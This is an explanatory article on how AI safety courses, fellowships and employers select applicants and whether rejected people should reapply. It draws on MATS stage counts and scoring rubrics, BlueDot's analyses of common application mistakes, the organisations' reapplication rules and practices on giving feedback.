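# Reapplying after rejection from AI safety jobs, courses and fellowships

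## How AI safety programs select people, and their rules on applying again

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems. People usually enter the field through an introductory course, a research fellowship of a few months, or a job at a company, nonprofit or government body. The best-known fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants, often with a note that places were limited, and the common advice is to build new evidence of skill and apply again. How good that advice is depends on the reason for the rejection. The organisation may have had few places and chosen on little evidence, or the application may have lacked something the applicant could supply next time. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the selectors look at, how many people they accept at each stage, and what they say about reapplying.

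### Courses, fellowships and jobs

Introductory courses have the lowest entry requirements. The best known come from BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit that runs free online courses. Each cohort (the people who start a course together) splits into groups of about eight, who do the reading and then discuss it with a facilitator. BlueDot's course on artificial general intelligence (AGI) strategy is open to people of all backgrounds. BlueDot wants applicants to its technical course to have a basic grasp of how developers train large language models, and applicants to its project sprint to have some coding experience. It also has a short self-paced introduction with no prerequisites. Courses run often. In November 2026, BlueDot was taking applications for four of them, with deadlines on the 15th, 22nd and 29th.

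A fellowship is closer to a job. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is a full-time program of ten to twelve weeks that pairs fellows with research mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS picks the people it can move fastest towards leading their own research, rather than those who would gain most from the program. MATS can therefore reject someone who would learn a lot there and accept someone who needs the program less.

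Other fellowships test similar things in a different order. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes three rounds in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. The first is a written application, with a 20-minute abstract reasoning test for some applicants. The second is a paid work test, a task that resembles the real work, and the third is an interview and reference checks. GovAI looks for clear writing and reasoning, relevant expertise, judgment about which research directions deserve time, and openness to feedback. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of safety research under mentors from the AI company Anthropic. For selection, Anthropic lists a check of the application and references, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion.

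Employers spend longer on each candidate. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a résumé review, introductory calls, at least one skills assessment, and four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says on its *Careers* page that it usually hires through some combination of a coding screen, take-home tasks, interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. It pays for the tests and the trial. Candidates for technical jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, submit a CV and a short statement, then go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. An AISI job notice, *Expression of Interest - Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, says the institute may use AI tools to summarise and prioritise applications, but that people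 make every decision.

An application does not always reach the people who are hiring. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Google DeepMind was encouraging candidates to fill in an extra form in case the company's systems screened them out (republished by Deccan Chronicle as *Google's AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌DeepMind招聘“避开自家AI”？* (2026), reported that the AGI safety team had warned candidates that the application system sometimes rejected good CVs by mistake or took a long time to pass them on. A Google DeepMind spokesperson denied that the system wrongly filters people out, and said the form sent applications to the team without a recruiter's review. On either account, some candidates who used only the ordinary route could be rejected before the team saw their applications.

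### MATS, summer 2026, stage by stage

MATS has more detailed public figures than any other program in the field. They come from an unsigned web analysis of its application data, generated on 10 May 2026, and mainly from the page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS's own page for the cohort, *Summer 2026*, does not give the stage counts, but it lists 120 fellows, which is consistent with the 126 offers in the analysis.

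At MATS, a track is a broad research area, such as Empirical or Theory. A stream is one mentor's or team's project area within a track, and applicants apply to each stream separately. A ranked applicant is someone on at least one stream's list of people it would take.

| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
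| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invitation to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Place on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on the waitlist.

In Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose their tracks. MATS used a large language model to remove those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Only 212 people were eliminated at this stage.

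Stage 2 did most of the cutting: 1,187 people, or three in five of those still in. MATS again had a language model grade the written materials, this time against scoring rubrics. In the Empirical track, by far the largest, it combined the grades into one number:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was weighted 50% for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS scaled the research score by how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they were aiming for. Applicants with direct experience kept their full research score, while those with adjacent experience kept 85% and those with distant experience kept 60%.

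If every score runs from 0 to 100, research can add at most 50 points to the composite, but that multiplier limits an applicant with distant experience to 30. The 20-point difference is more than soft skills (15) or machine-learning engineering (17.5) can add. It would lower the score of a strong physicist with no AI research experience, or of a good AI researcher who applied to streams that don't match their experience. Roughly the top 600 Empirical applicants by composite went through.

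Mentors took over selection in Stage 3. In each stream, they read the applications, invited some applicants to interviews or work tests, and made a ranked list. Of the 804 applicants who reached this stage, 285 were not invited by any stream, and another 330 were invited by at least one but not ranked by any.

Mentors' criteria at this stage vary a good deal. According to the front page of the same analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), streams that study the inner workings of models gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it has bad aims) favoured software engineering and soft skills. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda runs a separate selection process, which Kidd described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Applicants spend about ten hours on a small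 research project of their own, with AI tools if they like, and present their findings.

MATS rejects applicants at very different stages. It rejected nearly two-thirds of them, 1,399 people, before the mentor review began. About one in six of those who reached the review received an offer, and among ranked applicants two in three did. It would help rejected applicants to find out which stage they reached before deciding whether to reapply.

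The odds also differed by track, although the figures need care because people could choose several tracks at once:

| Track chosen | Applied | Got an offer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

An applicant who chose both Theory and Empirical and got in through an Empirical stream counts in both rows, so the Theory figure is not the success rate of Theory streams.

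MATS has changed its selection process since summer 2026, so a person it turned down then will face somewhat different steps next time. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review; before that, each stream sifted its own applicants. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS had seven tracks and added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first application. Applicants to the empirical track also took one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test for those who reached that stage. At the end, MATS matches people to streams using rankings from both sides.

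### How selective MATS is, and how that has changed

MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, and the figure for summer 2026 is 5.7%. Much of the variation in that range depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that in its latest round MATS had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, but 6.5% to 7% of those who then applied to particular streams. He thought the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted closer to 2%.

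Kidd also reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Other numbers support the 7% figure. MATS reports 98 fellows on its page for the cohort, *Summer 2025*, and the May 2026 analysis lists 1,454 completed applications in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which gives a rate of 6.7%.

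The 4.3% and 5.7% figures measure different things, so the increase does not show that MATS got easier to enter in 2026. Before that year's redesign, many people filled in the first form but never finished their stream applications. In 2026, MATS narrowed the applicant pool centrally before anyone reached the streams.

The fall since 2022 is too large for that kind of problem to explain. MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in that first cohort, according to its page *Summer 2022*. If those fellows were a third of the applicants, about 95 people had applied. Four years later, there were roughly four times as many places and more than twenty times as many applicants. The news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, also reported a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over three years, and an admission rate close to Harvard's. But applications haven't risen with every cohort.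 The four cohorts before summer 2026 drew 1,184, 878, 1,454 and 1,296 completed applications, in that order, so how much competition an applicant faces depends partly on when they apply.

### Written rules on applying again

Anthropic and MATS both have written rules on reapplying, and the rules differ. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells rejected candidates that they may apply again after 12 months, or sooner if "something materially changes about your experience or skills". Anthropic does not define a material change, so the exception could be generous or narrow. It also says on that page that it cannot give feedback on résumés or interviews, so candidates have to judge for themselves whether they have changed enough and in the right ways.

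Anthropic does not say whether the 12-month period also covers the Anthropic Fellows Program. The rule appears in its answers about ordinary jobs, while a separate organisation, Constellation, handles fellowship applications. Anthropic takes these on a rolling basis for several cohorts a year, and mentions no waiting period in its call for applicants. If the 12 months did apply, a rejected applicant would have to skip several cohorts, so applicants have good reason to ask Constellation before assuming that it does.

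MATS has no waiting period. It encourages people to reapply, and says that an earlier application does not count against them and that it routinely accepts candidates who have applied numerous times. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. It sent final offers for the January 2027 cohort in early to mid-November 2026 and opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December, so people who missed out can try again after about a month. Applicants for the January cohort who had applied in an earlier 2026 round could sign in and start from their old answers.

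AISI has no stated rule on reapplying, but it plans for people to do it. AISI (2024) explains in a privacy notice for its research unit that it keeps unsuccessful applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers for a year after their latest application, so that it can consider them for other roles and invite them to apply. This suggests that it doesn't want rejected candidates to wait a year before applying again. Applicants who don't want to be contacted can ask AISI to delete their details.

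Google DeepMind's policy is less clear. Its interview guide answers a range of common questions but doesn't cover reapplying. In a Glassdoor review about an October 2025 application, one anonymous candidate quotes an automated email that mentioned a "cool down period" after a recent rejection for the same role, but doesn't give its length. The account is unverified, and at most it suggests a wait before reapplying for the same role. In an interview on the company's blog, a Google DeepMind researcher recalls failing to get an internship in 2016, then reapplying the following year and getting it.

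Of these organisations, only Anthropic has published a waiting period for reapplying, though candidates sometimes hear that six to twelve months is standard. OpenAI's interview guide, METR's careers page, GovAI's fellowship notice and BlueDot's course listings give no rule. Where no waiting period is published, candidates can ask the recruiter. For courses and fellowships, the earliest chance to reapply usually depends on the date of the next intake.

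## The view that most rejections reflect limited places and imprecise selection

Rejection letters often say that a program had too few places, and organisers have given good evidence that this is true. Jones (2024) wrote in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators limited places on BlueDot's March 2024 course on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), as it usually had before. MATS has to turn away mentors as well as fellows. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, and MATS expected to take 80.

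The Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first cohort and expanded to fit more people. Jacob, one of its organisers, wrote that it still turned away some top candidates for lack of room. Jacob also thought reviewers had misread the applications of "surely a handful" of others. That is a small share of several hundred, and Jacob attributed most of the unsuccessful applications to a weak grasp of the field's priorities, which applicants could fix.

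Lateral claims that there were too few places and that reviewers made mistakes about who should get them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a program could have too few places and still choose accurately.

### Two meanings of "limited capacity"

In the strict sense, a rejection reflects limited capacity when the program wanted the applicant but had no place for them. MATS's summer 2026 waitlist gives a count of these near misses. It included 63 of the 2,077 applicants without an initial offer, or about 3%, and 9% of the 678 who reached mentor review and got no offer.

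The true number is probably higher, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to list everyone they would be happy to supervise. But even if mentors had wanted everyone they reviewed, near misses would have made up only a third of those without an offer.

How strong an applicant must be to get in depends on the number of places. MATS chose its cutoff for Empirical applicants to leave a number that mentors could manage to review, so those just below it may have been capable. While MATS's acceptance rate has fallen, measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings and coding scores, have risen consistently, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Some people MATS rejects now would probably have got in a few years ago. A new fellowship in Cape Town took ten fellows, about 1 in every 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative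 AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. That ratio doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants the program would have accepted if it had more places.

In the strict sense, the view reassures rejected applicants that they were good enough and could reasonably apply again soon with much the same application. In the wider sense, it reassures them only that the rejection doesn't show they are unsuited to the field. That is as true of someone who missed by 1,500 places as of someone who missed by one, so it doesn't help either of them decide what to do next.

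Rejection letters tend not to make clear whether an applicant narrowly missed a place or needs much more preparation. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which began with letters from 20 organisations, found that almost all of them encourage people to reapply and that many organisations send every rejected applicant the same letter. A follow-up post, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, offers one template for near misses and another for people who need a lot more preparation. Both give a shortage of places as the reason for rejection, but only the near-miss template says the applicant was among the strongest.

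Praise isn't a reliable sign either. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, an applicant with many rejections calls the usual line about being impressed by their profile "a bit hollow", and suggests that programs give promising people a reference instead. Some programs do vary their rejection letters. Lateral sends its top rejected applicants a different email, and ML4Good, which runs training bootcamps, has seven versions, including one that puts applicants who came close on a waitlist. Applicants can learn more from a waitlist place or a plain statement that they came close than from "We had limited places" alone.

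### BlueDot's check on its own decisions

The evidence on imprecise selection is better than one might expect, because two programs have gone back and checked their decisions. BlueDot's reviewers had scored each application to the March 2024 course on several measures. They then used the scores and their own judgement to give it one of five grades, from "strong no" to "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted people with a "weak yes" or "strong yes", and some with a "neutral". After the course, Jones compared the "strong yes" participants with the others:

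| Result on the course | "Strong yes" | Other participants | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% | No |
| Highly engaged (missed at most one session) | 28% | 30% | No |
| Facilitator recommended them | 11% | 5% | Yes (p = 0.04) |

High-quality projects had to be novel, well-communicated work that others in AI safety would find useful. The top grade made almost no difference to attendance or the rate of high-quality projects, but it was associated with facilitators' recommendations. A gap this large would occur about 4% of the time by chance alone, but with three comparisons the chance of at least one such result is closer to 12%, so this is modest evidence.

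Jones suspected two effects were cancelling out. People with a "strong yes" were often keener, but they were also busier, and some skipped the project because they already did similar work in their jobs. One participant in national security did an interesting-sounding project but couldn't share it. Measures like these will miss some of the people BlueDot most wanted.

Project quality did differ by career stage. PhD students produced high-quality projects 27% of the time, against 6% for postdocs and professors, although Jones picked out the best and worst groups after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a gap. Jones also concluded that grades had some predictive power, because people graded "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". That comparison is partly circular because BlueDot counted anyone with a "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever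 they went on to do, so "neutral" people were bound to be under-represented.

All of these figures compare accepted people with each other. BlueDot only spot-checked the people it had rejected. Jones looked up a few of them and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them, because they had shown strong skills in their applications and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already entered it. This confirms that BlueDot made mistakes, but a few profiles are not enough to estimate how often. BlueDot has since changed its application form, so the results may not describe its current selection.

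### How well MATS predicts its mentors' ratings

MATS has a larger dataset. Its mentors rate fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well information from the application could have predicted the average of these four ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026. The information included education, coding-test score and level of experience. For the later two cohorts, it also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation.

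The measure of success is R², the share of the differences between fellows' ratings that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that the application predicted no better than guessing the average. MATS got 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, from 57, 67 and 55 fellows respectively. Even 0.34 helps little with an individual, because the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than from guessing the average.

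MATS states in its summary that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but two of the three figures in its table are higher. The true values may be lower, though, because MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had used to derive them, which inflates R² (the share of variation explained). With 57 people, five useless features would produce an R² of about 0.09 on average, slightly more than MATS got in the first cohort. The standard correction gives roughly zero, 0.23 and 0.12 for the three cohorts, counting five features in the first and nine in each of the later ones.

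Weak prediction is normal in hiring. In a separate MATS comparison, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewers' scores alone gave an R² of 0.16 in one cohort and 0.18 in another, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, the best of the common hiring tools compared, and at 0.33 for work samples. Those estimates involve statistical corrections that MATS didn't make, so the match is rough, but MATS's reviewers seem to have done about as well as good selectors elsewhere.

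Some of the error also comes from the ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in mentors' scores, so a fellow the mentor liked tended to score well on all four measures. The ratings were also close together, with half of the fellows in summer 2025 scoring between about 6.6 and 7.8 out of 10. No application could predict small differences in a general impression very well, especially when the mentor and the project affect how a fellow does.

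MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* assessed the coding test using AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Cohort | Coding score and admission (AUC) | Coding score and mentors' later ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
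| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

Applicants with higher coding test scores were clearly more likely to get in, but they didn't get better ratings once admitted. With only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, the analysis could have missed a weak positive link. A high score didn't guarantee admission. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes getting a perfect 600 but no offer, and knowing people who got in with 500 or even 480. The May 2026 analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, though MATS has kept one.

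### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

These results can't show whether the people MATS rejected would have done just as well as the people it accepted, because mentors rated only the fellows. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls this the "selective labels" problem, in which an employer never finds out how the people it didn't hire would have performed.

The gap in the data distorts the results for the people who got in. Someone who gets into MATS with a poor coding score has usually impressed the selectors in some other way, perhaps with excellent research, while someone with a top score may have got in despite weaker research. Among fellows, the two strengths tend to offset each other, so the coding score looks less useful than it would across all applicants. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) shows how strong this effect can be. If a program adds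 two unrelated abilities with equal weight and admits everyone with an above-average total, selection alone creates a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47, between the two abilities among the people admitted.

A student group at Yale ran a fellowship on effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that interview scores had no clear relationship with how involved fellows later became. One commenter replied that the scores might still be useful for choosing fellows, since height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to pick tall ones. The organisers answered that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so selection couldn't fully explain the result. But their samples were tiny. For spring 2020, the plausible range for the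 correlation ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the interviews could have been very good at picking fellows or worse than picking at random.

MATS has some evidence about applicants below its cut because it let a few through by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 applicants missed the composite cut in summer 2026 but went on to mentor review because of top coding scores. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at that stage. Another 14 had trained with Neel Nanda and failed the central review, and eight of those were ranked, mostly through Nanda's own process. So some applicants below the cut were people mentors wanted. But these applicants were unusual. The coding group's average composite was a little above the average for everyone at mentor review, and far above that of the other rejected applicants. A ranking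 is also only a mentor's prediction, and doesn't show how these people did as fellows.

A Dutch medical school has the comparison that MATS lacks. Until the rules changed, applicants who failed its selection procedure entered a lottery weighted by school grades, and some got in that way. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) compares these students with those who passed selection. Within four years, 81.5% of the selected students had their bachelor's degree, as did 80.5% of those who had failed the first step of selection and 78.9% of those who had failed the second. Within three years, the gap was wider, at 64.2% against 57.4% and 50.9%, but it was not statistically significant. Only 57 students had failed the second step, so the study could have missed a real difference.

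This is the best support for the idea that rejected people can do as well as accepted ones, but it applies only partly to MATS. The Dutch students all had the grades to study medicine, while MATS's applicants range from experienced researchers to people with almost no relevant background. Among Empirical applicants in summer 2026, streams ranked 29% of those in the top fifth by composite score and under 1% of those in the bottom fifth. The cut caused much of that difference, since few low scorers reached a mentor, but mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers who did reach them. MATS says that selectors can at best hope to spot the people unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Bad luck is a plausible explanation for many of the roughly seven in ten top-fifth applicants who missed out, but a much weaker one for applicants near the bottom.

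## The view that a rejection usually points to something to change

Staff who read applications often attribute most rejections to one of a few common mistakes rather than to bad luck. If they are right, a rejected applicant should work out which mistake they made before applying again. BlueDot has published the most detail about these mistakes.

### BlueDot's counts of common mistakes

BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) attributes 89% of rejections from the June 2024 round of its alignment course to two mistakes. In 54% of the rejected applications, the applicant's path to impact (what they would do after the course, and how that would reduce risks from AI) was too vague. In another 35%, the applicant had misunderstood what the course was for. An earlier, similar analysis of a round of BlueDot Impact's AI governance course attributed 92% of rejections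 to four mistakes (BlueDot Impact, 2024).

| Main mistake | Alignment course | Governance course |
|---|---|---|
| Vague path to impact | 54% | 37% |
| Misunderstood the course's focus | 35% | 32% |
| Overly complex path to impact | under 1% | 17% |
| Contradictory goals | under 1% | 6% |
| Unclear achievements | 3% | not given |
| No achievements stated | 2% | not given |
| Other, mainly a lack of relevant skills or impressive achievements | 5% | not given |

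BlueDot's made-up example of a vague applicant wants to learn more about alignment, make better career decisions and become a leader in the field, which almost anyone could write. A strong applicant names their next steps, explains how the course would help with them, and connects them to AI safety. They can still be undecided, as long as they say which options they are considering and why. One of BlueDot's invented strong applicants is an actuary who enjoyed spending an afternoon on a spreadsheet estimating how much AI might add to cybersecurity risk.

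A misunderstanding of the course is harder to fix by rewriting the application. BlueDot gives the example of a bank's compliance lawyer who wants to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The governance course is for people who want to shape public policy, so this lawyer needs a different course or a different plan. A lawyer at Ireland's data protection regulator would be a good fit.

Some rejections involve both a mismatch and a shortage of places. BlueDot says it would probably accept a technically strong data scientist who wanted to remove bias from credit models, but would give priority to people working on catastrophic risks. If rejected, that applicant could truthfully blame either the focus of their application or the number of places.

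BlueDot got the alignment figures by having a language model sort the rejected applications into seven categories after it had made all its decisions. Staff wrote the categories from their experience as reviewers and checked random samples of the results. This is a reasonable way to count mistakes, but the shares add up to about 100%, so each application seems to have gone into only one category. Someone with a vague plan and weak technical skills would count once, so skill gaps may be more common than the table shows. There was also no category for good applications rejected for lack of places.

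The bigger problem is that BlueDot didn't sort the applications it accepted. Suppose a course accepts 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 54% of the 700 it rejects (378 people) have a vague plan. If only 10% of the accepted applicants were vague, then vague applicants got in 7% of the time and everyone else 46% of the time. If half of the accepted applicants were vague, the rates would be 28% and 32%, and having a vague plan would hardly have mattered. BlueDot's 54% is compatible with both cases. The first seems closer to the truth, since BlueDot says it exists to help people into high-impact careers, but the figures can't show what caused the rejections. BlueDot has also admitted it missed some good applicants.

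A later post from BlueDot Impact gives one reviewer's impressions of about 1,000 applications to its technical course, but no percentages. Most rejected applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked technical readiness, or given too little evidence of commitment. The last two problems depend largely on what an applicant has done. The reviewer considered watching videos and reading online posts a start, but wanted signs that people could work with the ideas, such as a written explanation of a technical concept or a small neural network they had trained, even if the code was messy. The course had accepted people with backgrounds in philosophy, biology and business.

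### Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants

MATS has data on both groups, so it can test some of these explanations. In summer 2026 it asked applicants to put AI risks in order, then scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. People who know the field's priorities probably also have more research experience, so the fourfold gap exaggerates what an applicant could gain by reading up on them. Still, BlueDot's account explains the gap better than chance does.

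In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob reports that Lateral decided to interview nearly all the applicants who explained the field's priorities clearly. Jacob adds that some applicants seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers, which didn't help them. An applicant who disagrees with the usual priorities is probably better off explaining why.

Using AI to write the application may be another avoidable mistake. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) ran detection software on applicants' explanations of how they had ordered the risks. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answers the software flagged as AI-written and 9.7% of those whose answers it judged human-written. The software makes errors, and MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers disliked AI text or the flagged answers were weaker. AI-written answers also consistently did worse at Lateral, which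 discouraged but didn't ban them. Jacob thought AI made weak applications slightly better and strong ones more ordinary.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* (2026) divides Empirical applicants at mentor review into tenths by application score. Streams ranked 14% of the applicants in the lowest four tenths, compared with 37% of those in the top two. Within the lowest four, they ranked 11 of the 58 people in the lowest tenth and 17 of the 56 in the third-lowest, but only one of the 62 in the fourth-lowest. These figures contradict the document's conclusion that applicants in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked".

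That table leaves out 216 people for whom MATS had no percentile. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) includes them and sorts everyone into fifths by where they stood among all 1,683 Empirical applicants. Among those who reached mentor review, streams ranked about 5% of people from the lowest fifth, 9% from the second, 10% from the third, 14% from the fourth and 29% from the highest. A low score made success much less likely at every point, but no score ruled it out. Anyone in the lowest fifth would do better to raise their score than to hope for a more sympathetic mentor.

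### Four kinds of rejected applicant

The author of the 2026 survey of rejection letters, which grew to cover well over 20 organisations, thinks the usual invitation to reapply is good advice for only some of the people who receive it, and divides rejected applicants into four types:

- **Near misses** would have suited the program, but it had no room for them.
- **People who need more skill** should first take a course or join a less advanced program.
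- **Long shots** might not suit the work even with more training.
- **Wrong-stream applicants** chose the wrong kind of program, such as a technical fellowship when their strengths are in policy, or are already qualified for a job.

The advice to reapply suits applicants who were nearly accepted, but a researcher who studies the inner workings of models probably shouldn't keep applying for communications fellowships. Almost half of the letters mention BlueDot, which is useful to a newcomer but frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses and is still being rejected.

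The types come from the author's judgement, and the survey has no count of how many people belong to each. They also leave out people who can't get a visa or afford to move. The same person can be a different type in different places. For example, the applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* got into MATS for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their résumé, though eight of the nine streams they applied to had turned them down.

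Some people, then, need to change where they apply. In autumn 2025, one project at SPAR, a part-time remote program in which mentors supervise research projects, received 249 applications, while another received five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The second group may have been keener or better qualified, so the extra applications may not explain the whole difference. SPAR tells rejected applicants that some of them need more skill before they reapply, while many did a lot right and need another try.

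### How much feedback applicants get

Most rejected applicants have to guess which type they are. Anthropic doesn't give feedback, and some programs send only a few generic sentences. In *On failing to get EA jobs* (EA is short for effective altruism), the pseudonymous Ávila lists 18 rejections, mostly from AI safety jobs and internships and mostly in the first round. Ávila wanted to know "Was it something I could change?" and suggested letting applicants ask for one sentence on the main reason, even a hurtful one.

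Some organisations give rejected applicants much more help. According to the survey of letters, one person who reached the third stage at MATS got long comments on their work test, many of them generated by a language model. Constellation describes what made past applicants stand out. MARS, a research program, writes again about a month later with more advice. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and offers them $400 towards help with future applications.

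Giving feedback on request may take less time than organisers expect. ERA, which ran a summer research fellowship on existential risks, turned down about 525 people in 2023. Only 23 of them (about 4%) asked for feedback, and ERA gave it to 19. At the same rate, MATS would have had around 90 requests in summer 2026. More people would probably ask if every rejection letter offered feedback, but even a few hundred single-sentence replies would be manageable.

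Promising detailed comments to everyone is much riskier. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a program that guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and received 298 applications. At ten minutes each, that is about 50 hours. The organiser had planned to delegate the work, but found nobody with the time, the communication skills and a good enough understanding of alignment research. The program started two weeks late, and only about 15 people took part. Feedback wasn't the only cause, since study materials had also taken longer than expected. Next time, the organiser plans to promise personal feedback to 50 people and give everyone else prepared explanations.

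Employers also worry about the law, because a careless sentence could suggest unlawful discrimination, and across thousands of emails someone will eventually write one. General feedback avoids most of this risk. An organisation can describe what its strong applicants did and what its weak ones left out, and let people compare their own applications, as BlueDot does with its lists of mistakes. But some of ERA's rejection emails, which it had filled with useful links, went to spam, so those applicants thought it had never replied.

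The survey also proposes that programs refer near misses directly to each other, or share a database recording each applicant's type. ERA did forward some candidates to other programs, so small-scale referrals are possible. A database would be harder, because programs may not trust each other's judgement and data protection law may limit what they can share. Applicants also have reason to be wary, because being recorded as a "long shot" in 2026 could hurt their later applications. Ávila would let organisations share a résumé for up to a year, but not evaluations or work test results, for fear that one bad performance would affect every later application.

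### What counts as new evidence

Programs and employers largely agree on what they want to see. Anthropic tells candidates to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé, and says about half of its technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience. MATS asks for similar evidence and credible references, and recommends mentored programs such as SPAR for people who need research experience. New work of this kind is also the most plausible way to qualify for an exception to Anthropic's 12-month wait before reapplying.

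A finished research project is probably the best thing to add. In an overview of its selection data, MATS calls publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts. The project can be modest. SPAR considers repeating a published experiment a solid start for technical applicants, and suggests that policy applicants write a class paper on AI policy or start a blog.

Applicants with references from people in the field do much better, partly because they have usually worked in the field already. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) found that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of those who didn't. Among Empirical applicants at mentor review, having such a referee predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). A reference from a supervisor who can describe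 a finished project should help more than one from a well-known researcher who barely knows the applicant, though MATS didn't test this.

Another course certificate is unlikely to help a reapplication much. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants ticked on the MATS form barely predicted who would be ranked (AUC 0.525). MATS attributes this to the count, which barely distinguishes one serious project from three superficial ones, and suggests asking people what they built, published or contributed. For introductory courses, evidence of commitment can be simpler. Jacob wanted to hear about people who had set up a Saturday reading group or taken time off work to study.

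The advice to join a mentored program is partly circular, since those programs reject most applicants too. Applicants can do independent projects and write publicly without being admitted anywhere, but the standard for that work may be rising. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that AI automation is raising the standard for human contributions. A reviewer can now learn little about an applicant from a small coding project that an AI model could finish in an hour, unless the applicant can explain why they chose the question and what they make of the result.

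### Faults in the application and gaps in skill

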